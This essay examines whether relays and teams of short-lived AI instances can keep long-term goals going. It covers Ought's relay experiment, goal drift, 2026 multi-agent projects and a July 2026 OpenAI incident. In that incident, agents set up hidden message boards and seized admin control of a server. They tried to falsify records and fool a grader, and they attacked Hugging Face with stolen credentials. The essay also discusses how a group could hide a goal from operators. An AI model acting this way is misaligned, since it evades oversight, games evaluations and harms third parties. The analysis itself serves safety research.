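From September to November 2018, the research organisation Ought tested what happens when people have to pass on hard intellectual work. It wanted to know whether people or AI systems could solve complex problems by breaking them into small parts, each of which someone could solve without knowing about the rest. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which need both a mathematical insight and a working program. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

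The first player saw only the puzzle and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player, who had seen none of this work, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until the website accepted an answer.

The players started 40 puzzles and solved four, spending 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans thought a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each, so the relay appears to have been much less efficient than working alone. But the effort was spread unevenly, and 15 of the puzzles had chains of five players or fewer. The average player took fewer than three turns and had little chance to get better at handing work on. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient, and Goldhaber later said the result settled little about the larger question.

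In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one puzzle for nearly seven hours, in ten-minute turns. Their program still had a mistake in one line at the end. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and a fairly large program, and ten minutes wasn't enough for that. One player remembered opening a ten-page document full of earlier attempts, with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players also helped their successors by labelling notes to show which parts to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document and listing what to do next.

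The time each new member needs to catch up limits how much work this kind of relay can accumulate. Suppose catching up takes one minute for every hour of earlier work. With ten-minute turns, reading fills the entire turn once the project contains ten hours of work, and progress stops. With 40-hour turns, this happens only after 2,400 hours of work. The limit is proportional to the length of a turn, and adding members doesn't raise it. A group can get past it only by condensing its notes or by dividing the project so that each member needs to read only a part.

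### Work that a stranger can't take over

The relay players' difficulties fit the main objection to the idea that a chain of short-lived instances can replace one long-lived agent. On many long tasks, an equally able stranger could replace a worker halfway through without trouble, after reading the notes and talking briefly with the person leaving. The stranger could take over processing ten thousand insurance claims, for example, or much of the work of building an ordinary website.

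Handing the work to a replacement through written notes would go badly for someone who has spent two months designing a new kind of software system or starting a company. They have learned hundreds of connected facts, such as which customer would leave if the price changed, or which part of the program breaks when someone edits another part. These facts aren't on the internet, so a model can't have learned them in training. The worker also can't tell in advance which of them will matter, so they don't know what to write down. A human may learn a new situation more slowly than an AI instance in the first hour but keeps learning for months, while the instance is limited to what fits in its context. On this view, a chain of instances can do many long tasks, but not the ones a takeover would depend on.

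One reply is that ten minutes is a very short turn, while recent models can finish some tasks that take a person a week. They also read far faster than people, so catching up should take a smaller share of each turn. Results from human players with ten minutes each are therefore weak evidence about the limit for these instances.

A group can also redesign its work so that strangers can take it over. Programmers divide large systems into modules and write tests for each, so a newcomer can repair one module without understanding the others. The 41 relay players learned only whether their final answer was right. A few tests on smaller parts of the program might have led them to the faulty line. Sceptics answer that dividing up an unfamiliar problem is often the hardest part of solving it, and that it takes the understanding that the chain lacks. They add that real bureaucracies work partly because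 employees ignore the official division of labour when it makes no sense. These are good objections to any scheme that fixes the division at the start, but they are weaker against a group that can revise the division as it learns, as AiScientist does when its orchestrator uses the latest results to choose which problem to tackle next.

A third reply is that an AI instance can leave behind much more than a departing employee can. The record can include every file it read, every command it ran and every failed attempt, and its successor can search all of this instead of relying on a summary. That helps most when the successor knows what to look for, and the player who opens a program with one wrong line doesn't know what to look for.

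These replies seem to show that there is no fixed barrier, though they don't show that a chain can do everything. In a group trying to gain influence over five years, strangers might be able to take over most of the work, such as earning money, writing software and answering messages. But the group would also need some judgments that depend on knowing particular people and events well, and those might decide whether it succeeded. The objection weakens as instances become able to work for longer, because each can then build up more understanding before passing the work on.

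### How a goal drifts

Even when work passes on smoothly, its purpose can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose an operator asks a group of instances to shorten customers' waiting times without making the answers worse. For a month, every problem that comes up concerns waiting times, so an instance that is about to end leaves the part about quality out of its summary for its successor. The successor reads the summary and starts giving shorter, less helpful answers.

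Small losses like this add up quickly. If each summary has a 2% chance of dropping the condition about quality, and each instance sees only the latest summary, the condition's chance of surviving n handovers is 0.98^n, or 36% for 50 handovers and 13% for 100. If every instance instead reads the operator's original request, with a 2% chance of misreading it, the hundredth instance still has a 98% chance of knowing the condition, because its predecessors' mistakes don't carry over.

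A goal can also drift as each summary changes its meaning a little. If the changes go in random directions, they partly cancel out, and the typical distance from the original goal grows with the square root of the number of handovers. If every summary changes the goal in the same direction, for example by leaving out caveats, the distance grows in direct proportion to the number of handovers. After 100 handovers, random changes typically add up to about 10 times the size of a single change, while changes in the same direction add up to 100 times. Copies of one model probably share the same habits when they summarise, so their goals may drift faster than those of a varied human staff.

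The 2% in this example is an assumption, and the real rate would decide whether a goal lasts for weeks or for years. AiScientist's results measure how much progress a team loses without its files, not how often its goal changes, so they don't provide that rate. But AiScientist's rules for those files suggest a safeguard. They specify which instances may write to each file. Instances can only add to experiment logs, plans keep their earlier versions, and only short-lived notes can change without leaving a trace. A group that kept its goal under similar rules could always go back to the original wording.

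An objective's meaning can change even if its wording is kept. Courts can apply an unchanged law for decades and end up with a reading that its drafters would not recognise, because each ruling builds on the one before. Passing on explanations can also do harm. In an experiment Goldhaber described, people improved their use of a tool but could pass on only a little information to the next user. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because they stopped experimenting too early.

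False beliefs can spread through a shared record in a similar way. One instance writes down a guess, a second changes its plans because of it, a third includes it in a summary, and a fourth receives the summary without repeating any of the tests. The newsletter Contraptions, in an essay partly written with AI, describes this pattern and applies it to the OpenAI agents of July 2026, many of which acted on a mistaken theory of how their work would be scored.

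Drift affects harmful goals as well as harmless ones. A group with a goal that its operators would reject might have to describe it vaguely in any file the operators could read, and later instances could more easily misread a vague description. Secrecy might therefore make the goal less stable, although instances could also keep their notes where nobody looks.

### Staff who are copies of one another

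Human organisations deal with drift partly through people who stay a long time and remember what the founders wanted. AI groups may have no such members, but they have advantages that human organisations lack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described many of these in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay about future companies in which AI systems do every job, including management. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

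Patel thought people paid too much attention to how clever individual AIs would be and too little to the fact that they can be copied. A firm could copy its best engineer with all her tacit knowledge, or an entire team whose members work well together. Copies of one chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. A central model could also absorb what the copies learned and produce better copies. If this worked well, it would remove much of the handover problem, because a new instance would start out knowing what earlier ones had learned. Without it, instances have to rely on what their predecessors wrote.

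Copying makes handovers easier even without that step. Nelson and Winter noted that every firm develops its own dialect, with local names and meanings that a recruit has to learn. Two copies of the same model already share a way of expressing things, so the reader is more likely to understand a note as the writer meant it. Replacement is also easy, so losing any one instance hardly matters. If an instance becomes confused, the operator can end it and start another from the last good version of the files, or start five and compare what they do.

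Nelson and Winter thought that employees do good work partly because they expect to stay and be rewarded later, and that they resist changes that threaten their position. A short-lived AI instance has no career to protect, so a group of instances might change its routines more easily than a firm does. But each instance may also have no stake in how the project turns out, and it can't remember why the group adopted a rule.

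Patel expected copies to avoid the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests instead of their employer's. But he thought the problem would get worse between the AIs running a firm, which would know everything about it, and the shareholders outside, who would know almost nothing. He also drew on the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that a firm's internal planning needs an outside measure of success, such as profit, to keep it in touch with reality. A group with a hidden goal might have no such measure, so nothing would correct it when it drifted.

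The blind spots that copies share affect handovers as well as votes. A new employee often notices problems that everyone else has stopped seeing, but a new copy of the same model will probably resolve an ambiguous instruction as its predecessor did and find the predecessor's notes sensible. Mixing models would help here too, though it would cause some misunderstandings between them. Human staff also leave a few at a time, so somebody usually remembers how things used to work. But when an operator switches a group of instances to a new model, every member changes on the same day and has to work from notes that a different model wrote.

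## What deliberately built teams of agents have done

The relay players and AiScientist worked on projects that a skilled person could finish in hours or days. During 2026, developers gave teams of AI instances goals that would take human teams months or years. People set every goal, so these projects show how well a group can pursue a goal it is given, not whether it would acquire one of its own.

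### A C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he had Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch in February 2026, without internet access. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run.

Sixteen agents worked at a time. Each was a loop that started a fresh instance, let it work until it stopped, and then started another with the same prompt. Over two weeks the loops ran nearly 2,000 instances, which together wrote 100,000 lines of code. This cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per instance.

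The team had no orchestrator, and its members couldn't message one another. An instance claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder. If two instances claimed the same task, Git, the version-control software that programmers use to combine their changes, forced the second to pick another. When an instance finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and deleted the file. Most instances worked on whatever problem seemed the most obvious one to do next, and those that got stuck often left a list of failed attempts for their successors.

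The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Compilers produced by the previous model, Opus 4.5, could pass the test suites but could not build any large real program. The new compiler still needs GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are switched off. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler engineer Chris Lattner thought it looked more like a "competent textbook implementation" than an experimental research compiler. Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the newer model could do.

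Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. When agents began breaking old features, he set up a system that tested every change and enforced the results more strictly. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could take a different one, but compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini divided the problem for them by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so the agents could again work in parallel, each on a different bug.

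### A web browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at the programming-tools company Cursor, began with a single agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, he recalls asking Claude Opus 4.5 to plan and build a web browser. The agent lost track of what it was doing and repeatedly announced success when it was far from finished.

Lin then tried a team of equals that claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock so that only one agent could change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Replacing the lock with a looser system reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

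The design that worked has a planner at the top that is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It creates tasks and can hand whole areas to subplanners, which can divide their areas in the same way. Workers each take one task, know nothing about the rest of the project, and send the planner a single report at the end with their results and concerns. Hundreds of agents ran at once for about a week in January 2026 and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin puts the token use of Cursor's experiments in the trillions but gives no price. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

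The browser was only a demonstration. Willison tried it and reported, in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that its pages were legible but had obvious glitches. In a different project, Cursor's agents spent over three weeks moving the company's own code from one interface framework to another. The new version passed the automated checks but still needed careful human review.

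Nobody intervened during the browser run, but Lin had changed the instructions between runs. An early instruction to implement the web's technical standards led agents to spend too much effort on features that hardly anyone uses. One early version had an architecture that could not have supported a full browser. Lin blamed his own specifications for this, since the agents followed bad instructions as faithfully as good ones. None of the system's planners corrected the problem, and perhaps none noticed it.

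By July, Cursor had rebuilt the system around the same split between planners and workers, with version-control software designed for agents. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a test in which the old and new teams had to rebuild the database SQLite from its documentation. With the model Grok 4.5, the new team passed 80% of a hidden test suite in four hours. The old team got out of control, and the researchers paused it before its second hour. Both teams had the same models and time budget, so the large difference came from better organisation.

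### Fermat's Last Theorem

The strongest case from later in 2026 is a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, and mathematicians had been working for years on a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. In August, dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic completed one in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. Their proof has 13 million lines.

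Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores each statement to be proved and links it to the smaller statements on which it depends. An agent can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on, so it doesn't have to know the project's history. Agents also checked whether one another's statements were true before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents did have a published version of Wiles's argument to follow, and they adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

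In November, Anthropic repeated the work with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that they finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as before and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. They worked without Prove2Me, and no researcher steered them. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each had its own isolated machine, and they coordinated through Git and a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work.

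This is impressive, but the November team had a head start. Anthropic gave it the theorem divided into 59 milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the August team had proved. These materials included some of the direction that a researcher and Prove2Me had supplied in August. The software also reminded the lead 19 times how long it had left and encouraged it to keep going.

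| Project | Agents | Duration | Reported cost | How agents coordinated | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 at a time, nearly 2,000 instances | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Git and task files | Tests, comparison with GCC |
| Browser | Hundreds at a time | About a week | Trillions of tokens across several projects | Planners, worker reports, Git | Instructions, revised between runs |
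| Fermat, August | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens | Prove2Me | Occasional priorities |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion output tokens | Lead agent, database, Git | Milestones, 47 proved lemmas |

In September, OpenAI announced that a larger team of 10,000 agents had solved a major mathematics problem in 88 hours, and outside mathematicians were then due to review the paper, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

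### When more agents help

None of these projects compared its team with a single agent given the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) makes that comparison on shorter tasks. It covers 180 configurations on four benchmarks, including a single agent and four kinds of team with matched budgets. Agents work separately and pool their answers in the first kind of team, follow an orchestrator in the second, talk as equals in the third, and both follow an orchestrator and talk directly to each other in the fourth.

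Orchestrated teams did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each item a player makes changes the materials available for the next one, so agents can divide little of the work. They still use part of their budget to communicate, which leaves less for the task. Teams also tended to gain little, or do worse, on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. These results come from 2025 AI models, and the statistical model that predicts performance from such factors explains only about half of the variation, so there must be many exceptions.

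Dividing work also has limits when time is all that matters. If a share s of the work has to happen one piece at a time, N agents can speed it up by at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 10% of the work is sequential, 16 agents are at most 6.4 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents are less than ten times as fast. Lin's twenty agents had the throughput of two or three, as they would if 30% to 47% of their work were sequential. Most of that share came from waiting for the lock rather than from anything specific to browsers.

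The other drawback is communication. Twenty agents have 190 possible pairwise conversations, and 1,000 have 499,500. If 999 helpers talk only to a lead, there are 999, which explains much of the appeal of a hierarchy. But information then has to pass through the lead, which may not receive it in time. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate this risk in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*. Suppose a worker reports only after finishing all H steps of its task, and at some random point its instructions turn out to be wrong. The chance that the lead hears of it within δ steps is δ/H. If the task takes 200 steps and a correction helps only within 20, the chance that the lead hears in time is 10%. When Feng and colleagues let workers pause mid-task to ask for new instructions or tools, success on three kinds of long task rose by an average of 9.1% relative to the best alternative.

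Agents can also fail to pass on what they know, even when they have every chance to. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favored the wrong option, but facts that only individual members had should have changed their minds. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running the most capable model, Claude Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%. The agents tended to settle on what everyone already knew. For a group pursuing a long-term goal, this could be a worse problem than slow communication, because only one member may have noticed the important fact.

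Searching for security flaws is much better suited to a team, since one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which were new and valid. The group, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million. Independent agents, which Anthropic had pointed at particular sections of code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million.

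Most of this apparent advantage disappears when only flaws in the core code are counted, and Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw there. The independent agents had been told to search the core code, while about half of the group's finds were outside it. The group gained a lot from choosing where to search, but a single agent could have been given the same freedom. Still, the two methods found largely different flaws, with only 12 in common, and members of the group built their own tools and began to specialise. Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to eventually outperform independent search.

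Agents found it harder to build something together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to make a web-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Larger groups got a smaller share of their proposed changes into the finished code, and this share fell most steeply for older models. Eighty agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and merged few of them. Newer models such as Opus 4.8 merged most of their changes, but did so by rarely working on the same files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and merged most of their changes.

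Assigning roles in the prompt, or naming one agent chief executive, made little difference to the games. This seems to conflict with Cursor's experience, where separate roles fixed most coordination problems. One possible reason is that Cursor built the roles into its software, while Anthropic only described them to the agents. Another is that no arrangement of roles would have helped, because the models had poor judgment about what makes a game good.

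### Finishing sooner and getting further

A team might finish sooner than a single agent, or it might reach a goal that a single agent couldn't reach with the same budget. The evidence that a team finishes sooner is strong when the work can be divided. The November Fermat team used 28,700 agent-hours. One agent working at the same pace would have needed more than three years to work that many hours. It would have avoided some duplicated work, but it could hardly have finished in a couple of days.

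Whether a team can do more than a single agent depends on what counts as a single agent. No single instance could have written the C compiler, because the project used two billion input tokens, far more than fits in one context. But a single loop that started one instance after another, with the same tests and files, might have managed it, though at the same pace its 2,000 instances would have taken about 32 weeks. Carlini reports no such run. Lin had one agent build a simple browser without JavaScript, after switching to a model that followed instructions better. He moved to many agents because one would have taken far too long to build a complete browser.

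The best evidence that a team can get further for the same money comes from AiScientist. Chen and colleagues found that, using the model GLM-5, AiScientist scored 33.7 on reproducing published research, at $12.20 a paper. A basic single agent scored 22.6 for $4.90, and one that kept going for many more rounds cost $54.90 but scored no higher, at 22.4. However, a good part of AiScientist's lead comes from its shared files, and a single agent can keep files too.

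Lin suspects that teams work better mainly because they use context efficiently. A planner's context never fills up with details of the code, and a worker can use its whole context for one narrow job. If he is right, a team should do better than a lone agent with the same budget even on medium-sized tasks. His SQLite experiment doesn't test this, because it compared one team with another. The budget-matched results support his explanation for work that can be divided but contradict it for sequential work, where splitting the context does more harm than good.

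Some evidence suggests that teams get further than a well-organised chain of single instances on divisible tasks lasting up to a day, but there is little direct evidence on longer projects. This may matter less than it seems for a long-term goal, because a chain is already a group of short-lived instances. Running many at once mostly affects how long the work takes, though the difference can be between a day and years.

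### Where the persistence came from

In each successful project, something outside the instances kept the work going. Carlini's instances couldn't end the compiler project by deciding that they were done, because a loop always started another instance. One instance did once stop its own loop by accident, when it shut down the program running it. Git kept every version of the code, so bad changes could be undone. Lean rejected any proof with a gap, however confident the agents were in it.

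Each new instance used the compiler tests both to catch errors and to work out what to do next, which is a large part of pursuing a goal. Carlini thought the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. Cursor, by contrast, found that work stalled when it required every change to be free of errors, because many agents rushed to fix the same small fault. Allowing a low, steady rate of errors and cleaning them up in a final pass worked better.

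Projects without a good test went much worse. The fantasy games ran too fast for human players and had interfaces nobody could understand, whichever model built them. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026) reports that 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a flourishing society. They soon formed a hierarchy, created posts such as "sole fertilizer operator" and asked permission for trivial actions, but they never secured a steady food supply.

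A group pursuing a goal that its operators didn't want would probably have no human-written tests for that goal. It might still find a usable measure, since an amount of money or a number of running copies is easy to check. It would also have to notice when its plan was failing, as Lin did when he rewrote the browser instructions. The Fermat agents did some of this themselves, rejecting false statements and revising their estimates of how long the remaining work would take. But they were working towards a theorem with fixed wording, along a route that mathematicians had already found.

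## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

People designed the compiler, browser and Fermat teams and told them what to achieve. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed a team that nobody had planned. They found a way to leave messages for one another and divided up the work of cheating on a test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets.

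OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and a longer technical report gives the details. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three researchers found during six days that OpenAI let them work at its offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and a copy of the main message board. OpenAI could remove non-public information before they published.

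### Impossible tasks and a shared server

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret piece of text called the flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. The test's designers estimated the share at 30% to 40%, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

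OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents at once, each a separate instance with its own task and budget. Some budgets were large enough for several days of work. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

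The agents had no direct internet access and no tool for talking to one another. But they all installed software from the same internal server, which didn't hide one user's activity from another.

Agents had already exploited this in May, while OpenAI was training the research model. One agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a missing file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own, and by late June agents had taken administrator control of the server. Their traffic crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased all the messages. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026) says that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut the operation down. But OpenAI's technical report says that, although some staff had noticed message-board activity in May and June, the leaders who handled the crash did not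 realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within a day. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the board that most of them came to use. It had concluded that the task was impossible, and had noticed that other agents could see the names of folders it created on the server, so it put a request for ideas in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

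Most of these agents were stuck. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. The agents that took part were probably well under a tenth of all those running, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a typical agent would do.

### A goal built on a mistake

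Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was right, so they could all have submitted a calculated flag and passed.

They didn't, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already showed the calculated flag. Because of this belief, agents with different tasks shared the problem of convincing a grader that they had earned the flag properly. Some tried to replace the impossible programs with easier ones, some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and some tried to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. Any of these solutions could have helped all of them.

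The agents did correct some of their other mistakes. Their virtual machines occasionally reset without warning, and the agents first blamed memory errors, but they dropped this theory when several reported resets with little memory in use. Another agent predicted the next wave of resets from very little data, and when the prediction failed, others soon pointed it out. The belief about the grader survived because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so the agent never learned whether it had passed.

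### Handover, delegation and rules

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and posted a compressed file of its findings and unfinished projects. The successor used the file to skip an investigation the founder had already done. This went much better than most handovers between Ought's relay players, who sometimes spent a whole ten-minute turn reading. The founder also kept running alongside its successor, and later that day it tested a technique from one of the successor's projects.

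The successor decided to build a way to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that came from the successor, directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from one in six to one in two. The successor was important, but it didn't run the whole group. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

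Agents also specialised. Some "owned" a project, some recruited volunteers for experiments, and some searched for passwords or maintained shared tools. They developed commands such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid spoiling one another's work.

These rules sometimes worked well. One team kept a shared file that only its owner was allowed to change. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't answer, another agent that had a copy hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what a teammate had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for any veto and then restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent for taking over. But another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then treated their silence as consent. Agents also ignored requests to pause and overwrote one another's work.

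New conventions spread by copying. An agent created the first personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent came up with the same idea because the main message list had grown too long, and within about eight hours others were copying it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

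### Members who risked their own tasks

No agent could watch the grader grade its own answer, because its run would already be over. On 9 July one agent proposed that, before submitting, an agent could leave behind a small program to report to the board whatever it observed during grading. An agent that did this might fail its task if the program had a fault, and it could gain nothing from the report.

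Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it, with limited results. The agent that proposed the idea also set up a program, but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own score too high. The successor later read about these attempts, put a series of agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit others that had little time left. Most attempts failed, but on 11 July, after several agents had helped one volunteer prepare, the volunteer's program reported part of the command that started the grader.

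This is the incident's clearest case of a group doing something no member could have done alone. A longer-lived agent could not have done it alone either, because one agent's run had to end while others were still there to receive the result.

Other volunteers agreed to disable their own target programs to test whether the server would supply the easier replacements, though this would almost certainly make them fail. One recruiter pressed a poisoned agent to take part, saying that it had no score left to lose and that the information could save hundreds of others. The agent was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but decided that its earlier promise and the value to the others mattered more. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. Another agent volunteered to try to force a reset and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others were warning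 everyone not to repeat the test.

Many volunteers believed they would fail anyway, so they thought they were giving up little. But an agent with a very large remaining budget also agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to. Wijk and colleagues saw almost no explicit trading of favours and no sign of agents free-riding on the shared work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July the founder suggested looking for a way into Hugging Face, where it hoped to find records of other AI agents attempting similar tasks. The next day an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent read data from the company's internal systems.

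Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack. Participation then rose to over 90% of the 533 agents already active there, although some may have joined only briefly. By the afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and the attack accounted for about 60% of the board's messages and files. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process users' data, copied four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

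Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reason or reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
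| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting their target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The AI system judged that about 60 of the 100 mainly wanted to understand the grader and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help with a shared problem, and only a quarter because another agent had told them to. A discovery that everyone could read seems to have influenced the group more than its coordinators' orders did. The agents' reasons were often vague, though, and one of the main coordinators had little more than a hope of finding something useful on Hugging Face.

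Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. OpenAI describes one that paused because it had no permission to harm a real company, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, but no agent tried to alert a human. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the message as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent used the same handle as the one that had found the stolen credentials.

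### Whether the group outlasted its members

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them but could not identify it. All 11 agents they identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. Activity on the board fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

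The messages and files outlasted the coordinators, so this was a rough test of whether a shared record can keep a project going without its leaders. The attack on Hugging Face faded, but the surviving agents returned to the software server and gained administrator access to it on 13 July. A new coordinator appeared, and the signatures date from that morning. It is hard to say how much the loss of the coordinators mattered, because there were also far fewer agents left and the attack had produced nothing useful about the grader.

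Message boards probably returned after OpenAI wiped the first one because of how the model had been trained, rather than because the group had survived the loss of its whole record. PHASEONE10841 didn't even know about another board that agents had started a few hours before its own, and nothing suggests that it was trying to restore the one from May. But OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents were using the first board, and it found that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels. A fresh instance could therefore start with a tendency to look for other agents without having read anything they wrote. In this case, the model's weights probably carried a habit of organising, as well as general skill, from one set of instances to the next.

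There is better evidence that later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. After 13 July, a new wave of agents found the board and began signing messages in the same way. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents using a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server. They used these to regain administrator access, then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests.

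Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay on automated firms stressed the advantages of copying, retold these events as the rise and fall of three "civilizations". He compares the founder to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great, and describes the agents of 19 July as continuing the conspiracy of the dead. He is partly right about the continuity, since tools and conventions outlasted the agents that made them by several days, and the tools were useful to a different model.

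It is less clear that the goal outlasted any individual agent. OpenAI traced the 19 July alert to an ExploitGym run, so the later agents probably had their own reasons to want a way round the test. OpenAI gave each new batch much the same problem, just as Carlini's loop gave every new instance the same prompt. It would be harder for a group to keep pursuing a goal without new members being given it again, and these agents never had to do that.

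The incident was also short. The main board was busy for five days, and many agents ran for several of those days. The successor, which did much of the early coordination, was active for at least two days. The organised project didn't last much longer than its longest-lived members, so it provides little evidence about goals that take years.

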